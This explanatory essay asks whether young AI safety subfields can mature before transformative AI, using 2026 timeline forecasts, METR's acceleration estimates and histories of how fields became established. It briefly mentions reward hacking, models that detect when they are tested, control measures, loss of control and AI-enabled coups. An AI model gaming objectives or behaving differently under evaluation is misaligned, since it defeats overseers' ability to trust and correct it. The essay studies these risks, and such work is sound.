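# Short AI timelines and the time new safety subfields need to mature

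## What counts as a mature safety subfield, and which ones are new?

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Early writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether machines more capable than people might end human control over the future. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned such worries into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces three well-known branches of the field to that agenda. Alignment research tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, control research looks for ways to restrain a system that might misbehave, and interpretability research examines the inner workings of models.

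Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a wide definition that covers any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, including harms to privacy and from bias as well as catastrophes. They argue that, in practice, many researchers use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat the subject as a branch of safety engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, leaves out policy research and covers only technical work: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. The wide definition fits the newest research better, because much of it is partly political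 or philosophical, and some concerns harm that AI systems themselves might suffer.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" to mean any recognizably cohesive community of researchers studying a subject. A subfield is a smaller community of this kind within AI safety, whose members share a problem, a vocabulary and some methods. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to give a causal account of what happens inside a model. People who worry about the same danger but call it by different names and don't read one another's work are not yet a subfield.

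A subfield's age matters because there may be little time left for it to mature. Some forecasters expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, while others expect full automation around 2040. Either milestone could come shortly before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers in a new subfield tend to spend the first years settling definitions, arguing about scope and finding their first recruits. If transformative AI is close, they may still be doing this when companies and governments have to make the decisions the research was meant to inform. Age matters only as a rough proxy for how mature the work will be by then.

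### Three marks of maturity

Sociologists have studied how new fields establish themselves. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) discusses Scott Frickel and Neil Gross's theory of the social conditions under which a scientific movement emerges, gains adherents, wins prestige and reaches some institutional stability. *New academic fields as social movements* divides the process into differentiation (showing that existing fields cannot solve some important class of problems), mobilization of resources, and legitimacy-building with the academic establishment. Funders have their own checklists, such as the James Irvine Foundation's *The Strong Field Framework*, which has five headings: shared identity, standards of practice, knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding and supporting policy.

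These accounts agree that a field needs a common problem, people with resources, and some kind of standing. When time may be short, however, academic standing is the wrong test of maturity, because a subfield could win professorships and journals without changing anything an AI company does. A more useful test is whether the subfield has a shared framework, a steady supply of newly trained people, and results that outsiders use in decisions.

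A shared framework is a common statement of the problem that is precise enough for researchers to build on one another's work and find mistakes in it. One way to test for a shared framework is to give the same case to two teams that have never worked together and see whether they break it into the same parts. The teams may reach different answers, but if they cannot agree on what evidence would settle the matter, the subfield lacks a shared framework.

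A subfield has a renewing supply of trained people if new work would still appear two years after all its founders quit, from researchers whom others had trained and paid. That requires supervisors, courses or fellowships, and jobs for the people who complete them. A subfield that consists of a burst of papers from one circle of friends would not meet this test.

A subfield meets the test for outside use if we can name a decision, the person or body outside the subfield who made it, and the result they relied on. A company's decision to hold back a model because an evaluation crossed a danger threshold counts, but a government report that only lists the subfield among its concerns does not.

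A subfield can have one mark of maturity without the others because each depends on different people. A handful of authors can write a framework in months. Training depends on funders, universities and employers, and outside use depends on a company or regulator wanting help with a decision. Linköping University's *The origins of new disciplines in biology* is a project that follows 22 research areas over nearly two centuries. It starts from the observation that there are always more good ideas than resources to pursue them. So a sound framework can exist for years with hardly anyone employed to develop it.

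Casper and Mindermann write that AI evaluation is an immature field, even though risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Developers game and exhaust its benchmarks, laboratory results translate poorly to real settings, and some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes their good behavior hard to interpret. Companies and regulators needed some basis for their decisions and used what was available, so outside use alone is weak evidence of a field's quality.

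In child safety, by contrast, Casper and Mindermann call the science comparatively mature, with methods for filtering abuse material out of training data and for detecting it online. The obstacles to progress are a lack of standardization, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can remove from a model. More research would be of only limited help with the first two.

### Five subfields founded since 2024

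Five subfields took shape around texts that appeared between March 2024 and April 2025.

Safety cases came first. Researchers and legislators had been asking AI developers for evidence that their systems were safe, without saying what that evidence should look like. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers write a structured argument that a particular system, in a particular setting and for a stated period, is acceptably unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They sorted the arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe; control measures would stop it; it is trustworthy even though it could do harm; or credible AI advisers judge it safe. They expected developers to move down that list as AI grows more powerful. They also rated sixteen example arguments on practicality, strength and scalability, and none got full marks on all three.

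AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or robustly agentic AI by around 2035, though it does not claim that any given system qualifies. People might mistreat beings that can suffer, or make sacrifices for objects that cannot. The paper asks companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for relevant features, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

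Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence that could happen without an AI revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that participation, the pressure to serve people weakens. For instance, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, since economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

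Multi-agent risks arise when many AI systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for groups to fail: agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, such as unequal information and feedback loops. In one small experiment, one language model was trained on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The set-up is artificial, but it illustrates how agents can each follow a sensible rule and still fail as a group.

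*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that a small group of people might use AI to seize power. Coups have normally needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, and AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. Davidson had previously worked on takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

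None of these problems was new when its founding text appeared. Six British industries already used safety cases, and Clymer and colleagues took their diagrams and much of their method from older safety engineering. Philosophers had written for years about the moral status of uncertain minds, and Long and colleagues took one of their suggested assessment methods from research on animals. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's 2002 work on the slow erosion of human values and Paul Christiano's 2019 work on a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Work on multi-agent risk followed David Manheim's 2019 list of failure modes and is closely related to cooperative AI, which studies how AI can help people and machines cooperate. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper, begins with how people stage coups without AI, and economists had already discussed AI concentrating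 power in a few hands.

A subfield's founding date marks when a group formed around a shared text, not when someone first had the idea. For example, Atoosa Kasirzadeh described an "accumulative" route to catastrophe in 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment. By August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) had grouped the two accounts in one new class of scenarios and criticized them together. Criticism of a shared set of texts is a fair sign that a subfield exists, but it does not make the subfield mature.

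Author lists can overstate how many people work in these subfields. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has 44 authors, but it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. The groups also overlap, so adding up the names would count some people twice. David Krueger co-wrote the founding texts of both safety cases and gradual disempowerment, and Jan Kulveit, the first author on the gradual disempowerment paper, also contributed to the multi-agent report.

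### The window and what could close it

The window is the time left for human-led safety research to affect how transformative AI turns out. At least three events could close it, possibly before transformative AI arrives.

A new subfield could run out of time to mature if AI takes over most research. People might still follow and check the work, but they would no longer set its pace, and a project that needs years of human labor would come too late. This change has begun. Casper and Mindermann reported in July 2026 that developers use AI to automate major parts of safety and oversight inside their companies. It is debatable whether human work done before the takeover would lose all its value, since a good framework written beforehand might still guide the AIs doing the research.

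Another is that AI exceeds all human experts. AI could take over most research by being faster and cheaper, while the best human experts could still judge its output. Once AI is better than every expert, people lose that ability. Research on scalable oversight tries to preserve some of it. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a person who could not have found it alone judges which side won. Clymer and colleagues expected that people would eventually have to rely on AI advisers to justify the safety of other AI systems. That is reasonable only if there is already good evidence that the advisers are trustworthy, and people would need to gather much of it while they can still check it themselves.

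The window could also close through an irreversible decision, possibly while AI is still weaker than the best human experts. For example, a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers needed to run it) cannot take them back, and a successful coup might be just as permanent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which many firms and governments each hand over a little more influence to AI, until the loss is effectively irreversible. Because no single decision causes this, it may be hard to say when the loss became irreversible.

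These events could come in any order, and they do not threaten every subfield equally. Research on coups has to produce safeguards before anyone can attempt one, whatever the state of AI research by then. Mistakes about AI welfare might stay correctable for longer, but Long and colleagues give a reason not to count on it. People were slow to accept the evidence that farm animals matter morally, partly because they had come to depend on the industries that use them, and changing those industries will take decades.

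## How many years do forecasters think remain?

Forecasters predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and they choose different levels. They rarely try to predict when the window for safety work will close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines. They include the arrival of an AI with particular capabilities, the point when AI has taken over AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people who agree about the future can therefore name dates several years apart because they are dating different events.

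### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI taking over AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

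Paul Christiano's forecast is about as short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He has in mind systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have little chance of controlling. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a lower bar than beating every expert. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030.

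Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the same event a chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

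Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that his median estimate for transformative AI is 2038. Ord counts AI as transformative once it is able to take over the world and science and technology are advancing twice as fast as before. He chose this definition to mark the deadline for having an impact.

LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events), gives the latest date. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. Apart from the cost limit, this standard is easier to meet than the one that Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance of being met before 2028. Different milestones therefore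 explain only some of the spread in forecasts, and much of it is real disagreement. Timing may explain a little more, since the panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that led other forecasters to change their estimates in November.

### The evidence for a short wait

Much of the case for short timelines rests on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, close to a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had reached 27 hours. If the trend held for another year, they would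 reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

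It is less clear how far the trend applies outside tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

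If real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, a 33-fold gap matters less than it seems. It is about five doublings, so at METR's rate OpenAI's internal work would lag the chart by only a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing.

METR's second piece of evidence changed the forecasts more. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence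 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on an estimate of about twice the historical rate and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions targeted confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

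### From a doubling to a date

Some of the extra speed has causes other than AI, such as more computing power. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Combining that share with a doubling of speed, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate.

Two simple calculations give results near that number. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling in multiplicative terms, its contribution is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74. If AI instead supplies 80% of the increase from 1 to the measured 1.9, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The starting figure matters much more than the choice of formula. With METR's low value of 1.3, the first formula gives 1.2, and with the high value of 3 it gives 2.4. The low result is within the 1.15 to 1.3 speed-up that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, as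 Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A 1.7-fold or twofold acceleration may sound modest, but it requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. AI improves through more training compute (computing power) and through better algorithms, and researchers contribute only the algorithms. Suppose that each used to supply half of the growth. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra's own range is two to three times.
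2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone is not enough. In a simple economic model where labor and experiment compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold.

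Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is roughly consistent with AI making researchers ten times as fast. If it does, and better AI makes them faster still, the speed-up could compound quickly.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the acceleration into a date. One extends the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line and gives July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, depending on how it treats uncertainty. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. In the group's existing computer model, the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gave a median of February 2027.

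Most of these dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The staff reports, the data on how much research AI has automated and METR's measurement all come from inside Anthropic. If something about the company skewed METR's result, it probably skewed several of the estimates.

A superhuman AI researcher would still have to lead to AI that beats experts in other fields. Patel thinks it would, despite regarding current models as worse than people at almost everything. AI research has many measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and methods that improve these measures tend to be useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for general text and images. Patel expects these AI researchers to make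 as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

### How far the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates four times in twelve months. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, that speedup was larger than the group had expected.

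In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestone was again the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts moved partly because METR's measured horizons were doubling faster than the two had assumed. Part of the shift was also a judgment by Kokotajlo, who had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. He cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

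By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In their simplest model, the date depends heavily on a few inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would be equivalent to an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months instead of five, the date would be early 2030.

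In August, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder was January 2030. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland thought it likely that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive in 2027. The forecast had moved earlier by at least two years in less than three months.

Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that their model was wrong and list possible reasons, without settling on one. The February 2027 median is therefore hard to trust, since it comes from the same model, restricted to scenarios that were very unlikely under that model. Mowshowitz agrees with the move toward shorter timelines but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

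Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did so by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is a reason to discount LEAP's 2050 forecast, since its panel includes superforecasters, though 18 months is a short record for judging forecasts that reach decades ahead.

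### The case for a longer wait

Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, and each improvement speeds up the next. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil told Patel that the evidence does not justify high confidence in this scenario, and put the probability at 10 to 20% over the next three years. If improvement soon requires more chips or real-world data, it can go only as fast as people can supply them.

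Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report does little to settle that dispute. The report concerns the automation of AI research, but people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field, and the report gives them no new information about that step.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of it, but did not rule out experiment compute as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no extra help from AI.

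Staff reports of huge speed-ups also have implausible consequences. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times per researcher. The survey suggests that informal polls are a poor basis for estimating a tenfold effect. It does not refute the Anthropic reports, because it covers a different company and compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI.

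In his interview with Wiblin, Ord gives two further reasons for delay. First, he does not know whether AI research mostly requires hill climbing (making many small changes and keeping those that raise a score) or also needs rare creative ideas. Current models may be able to hill climb, but they have not yet shown that they can produce such ideas. Second, a new AI could be extraordinarily intelligent but lack experience. It might resemble a brilliant graduate who could get any entry-level job but is not yet ready to run a large company. Ord thinks this lack of experience could add six months to 20 years, depending on the job. He said this four months before METR's report on Anthropic, and even then he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

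In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and organizations change. Even if AI could already do much of the work of hospitals, courts and ministries, those institutions would still need time to reorganize around it.

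If this argument is right, some subfields have more time than others. Slow institutions would hold back gradual disempowerment, but not a small group attempting a coup. They also would not stop AI from taking over research inside the companies that build it, where adoption is already fastest.

### How old the subfields would be

A subfield founded in January 2025, about when work on gradual disempowerment began, would be about 3 years old at the end of 2027, 6 at the end of 2030 and 16 at the end of 2040. The table uses the end of each forecast year, and its last column gives the closing event that the forecast bears on most directly.

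| Forecast | Milestone | Age of the subfield | Closing event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027 | 3 years | AI takes over most research |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, 35–65% before 2028 | 3 years | AI exceeds all human experts |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year of November 2026, about one in three | Almost 3 years | AI exceeds all human experts; irreversible loss of control |
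| Legg | Minimal AGI before 2028, about 65% | 3 years | AI takes over research, perhaps only in part |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | 6 years | AI exceeds all human experts |
| Ord | Transformative AI, median 2038 | 14 years | AI exceeds all human experts; irreversible loss of control |
| Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | 16 years | AI takes over most research, along with other work |
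| LEAP panel | AGI, median 2050 | 26 years | AI takes over most research |

Comparing the subfield's age when the window closes understates how much the forecasts differ in the time they leave. In December 2026 the subfield is almost two years old. It has one more year if the window closes at the end of 2027, four if it closes at the end of 2030, and fourteen if it closes at the end of 2040. A four-year research program started in December 2026 would be a quarter complete at the end of 2027, would barely finish by the end of 2030, and could finish under Erdil's median.

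Single dates also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The subfield would be about two and a half years old at the first date and almost 46 at the second.

None of these forecasts covers irreversible decisions that could be made before any milestone in the table and leave safety research too late to help. Research meant to prevent those decisions may be too late even if it is ready by the 2027 dates.

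## How long do research fields usually take to establish themselves?

New research fields often take close to two decades to become self-supporting. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment traced the histories of ten academic fields that each tried to develop a particular technology. They judged a field established once it could attract money and experts for future work without depending on a small group of people or funders. This standard is closest to a renewing supply of trained people among the three marks of maturity, and it implies little about whether outsiders use the field's results.

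### Ten fields and their dates

Snodin and Kinniment looked for well-defined fields with a clear technological goal. They favored recent and large fields, partly because large fields are easier to document. They spent 10 to 20 hours on most fields, relying mainly on Wikipedia and web searches. For each year, usually from 1920 to 2020, they marked each of 29 factors as on or off, such as whether early prototypes existed or whether the field had a prestigious advocate.

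They also chose two dates for each field. The origin year is when someone first deliberately worked on the technology, which may be long after someone first had the idea. For DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, this was 1982, when Ned Seeman published the founding paper. The establishment year was more a matter of judgment. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, give these reasons for their choices:

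| Field | Established | Main reason for choosing that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having fusion programs |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop united the researchers |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers built the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers presented the first human-designed circuits |
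| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | A US funding initiative began, and several groups were active |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Cultured meat | 2013 | A public event unveiled a prototype burger |

These eight fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years to become established, with a median of 18. Genetic circuits were the fastest and cultured meat the slowest. The other two fields, atomically precise manufacturing (which aims to build objects atom by atom) and a program to repair the bodily damage that causes aging, had not become established after 31 and 40 years.

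The median of 18 years leaves out the two fields that failed to become established. Of all ten fields, one became established within 15 years and five within 19, and the sixth took 26. Snodin also gives a mean of 31 years, using a statistical method that allows for unfinished cases. That mean depends heavily on cultured meat, the only field known to have taken longer than the two unfinished fields had already gone without becoming established.

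A subfield founded in January 2025 will be three years old at the end of 2027, younger than any of the ten fields was when it became established. At the end of 2030 it will be six, and only one of the ten fields was established by that age. At the end of 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, it will be sixteen, and only three of the ten were established by that age.

### How far to trust the base rate

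Ten fields are a small sample. If they were random draws from all fields, a 95% confidence interval for the chance that a field becomes established within 15 years would run from under 1% to about 45%. Four of the ten became established between years 16 and 19, so moving two of those dates by one year would raise the share established within 15 years from one in ten to three in ten.

The dates could easily be wrong by that much. Fusion's establishment year is roughly halfway between false reports of success in 1951 and the declassification of the research in 1958. The same person chose each field's dates and recorded its factors, and may have favored years when several factors began to apply at once. Snodin found a pattern in the data that could reflect this bias, though real turning points could also explain it.

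The choice of fields could bias the base rate in either direction. Large, ambitious technologies may take unusually long to attract lasting support, in which case the sample would overstate how long smaller fields take. But fields that fade early leave few records, and Snodin found it hard to identify ones that had made some progress and then failed. Eight successes out of ten is therefore probably a higher success rate than new fields usually have.

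Safety research also differs from fields that build physical technology. Researchers working on genetic circuits had to wait for better ways to read and handle DNA, and Seeman worked for about 20 years before the tools were good enough to attract many other groups. Researchers who write about AI welfare or coups need no such equipment, and those who run experiments on AI models can often get results in weeks. This is a good reason to expect safety subfields to move faster, but we can't tell from it how much faster.

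Snodin and Kinniment also count a subfield's age from before its founding text appeared. For example, philosophers were working on the moral status of uncertain minds long before 2024. Suppose that a subfield founded in 2025 already had ten years of deliberate work behind it, so that it would reach age 16 at the end of 2030. Nine of the ten fields were still not established at age 10, and two of those nine became established by age 16. Two in nine is higher than the one in ten that were established by age 10, but it is still a low rate.

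### What usually came first

Nine of the 29 factors were mostly absent 20 years before establishment but present in at least six of the eight successful fields when they became established. One was risk-tolerant funding, meaning more than $1 million a year in 1990 dollars (about $2 million in 2021 dollars) from sources that accepted a real chance of failure. Another was a network of about five or more researchers in fairly regular contact. The fields also tended to have early prototypes, practical designs, practical work, a high-profile paper, powerful supporters, and a belief that progress was possible and would matter.

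Funding and networks are almost part of what it means for a field to be established, so we learn little from finding them in established fields. Prototypes are more informative. All eight successful fields produced their first prototype between their origin and establishment years, and neither failed field had one by 2020. Both failed fields also faced opposition from mainstream scientists, which none of the successful fields did when they became established. Funding alone was not enough, since both failed fields had received risk-tolerant funding for at least a decade.

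Most of the successful fields became established without a prestigious advocate, international competition, an idea that easily captures the imagination, or wide public awareness. Government interest was not essential either, though all of these might have helped. Snodin cautions that we cannot tell from the data which factors caused fields to become established, and a field may have lacked a prototype simply because its goal was very far off.

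A safety subfield can easily match some of these factors. A founding paper with several authors may provide both the high-profile publication and the network. A budget of $2 million a year would pay for ten researchers at $200,000 each.

A prototype is harder to match, because it has to do part of the job the finished technology would do. The multi-agent experiment with the emergency vehicle isn't a prototype of a safeguard, because it only demonstrates a danger. A safety case for a real AI system would count, even if the system had limited abilities, and so would a trial assessment of an AI model for features relevant to welfare. It is harder to say what would count for gradual disempowerment, since Kulveit and colleagues knew of no plausible concrete plan for stopping it.

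A theoretical result can occasionally substitute for a prototype. In 1994, Shor's algorithm showed that a quantum computer could break widely used codes. Government funding followed, and Snodin and Kinniment judged that quantum computing became an established field in 1996. However, it was the only one of their ten fields in which a theoretical result transformed views of the technology's importance.

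### How far ahead growth is predictable

It is hard to tell in advance which fields will grow. In Snodin's data, a field with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors was unlikely to become established the following year, and one with more than 20 had a good chance. That rule is based on only eight establishment dates and applies only one year ahead.

Kinniment also reviewed the literature on predicting growth from publications and citations. The methods do better than chance, but they work best about three or four years ahead. Many of the papers that will appear in less than two years are already being written or reviewed. Beyond five years, research communities split and merge so much that the groups in the forecast may no longer exist.

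Even the better methods make many mistakes. In 2020, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick tried to predict which research communities would grow by at least 10% a year for three years. For each correct prediction, they made about three errors, counting false alarms and fast-growing communities they missed. Such methods also need a body of published papers, so they are least useful for the youngest fields. Nobody can use them to predict with much confidence which of today's safety subfields will be thriving in 2030.

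### Bioethics and two failures

Much of AI safety resembles bioethics more than fusion, because bioethics mainly produces arguments, rules and trained people. Luke Muehlhauser studied the field's early growth in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) for Open Philanthropy, a large funder that wanted lessons for building up research on AI risk.

For decades, doctors had been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that the American medical profession mostly left to individual doctors, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment added to the pressure. Theologians, philosophers and others began to study these questions full-time. The Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, opened in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and other donors. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed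 in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Bioethicists had already written the textbook that instructors needed. Hospitals changed even faster. In a survey published in 1983, about 4% of larger hospitals had ethics committees. A presidential commission then encouraged other hospitals to create them, and two years later 60% of hospitals had one.

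Bioethics became a standard part of medical training about 15 years after its first major institute was founded, although the Belmont Report appeared after only nine. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. They paid for obvious things such as centers, fellowships and courses, and Muehlhauser thinks they were lucky that these had such a large effect.

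Part of that luck was a lack of competition. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that American doctors had left a vacuum of moral authority. In Europe, medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. Good research and generous funding may therefore achieve little if decision-makers already trust another profession.

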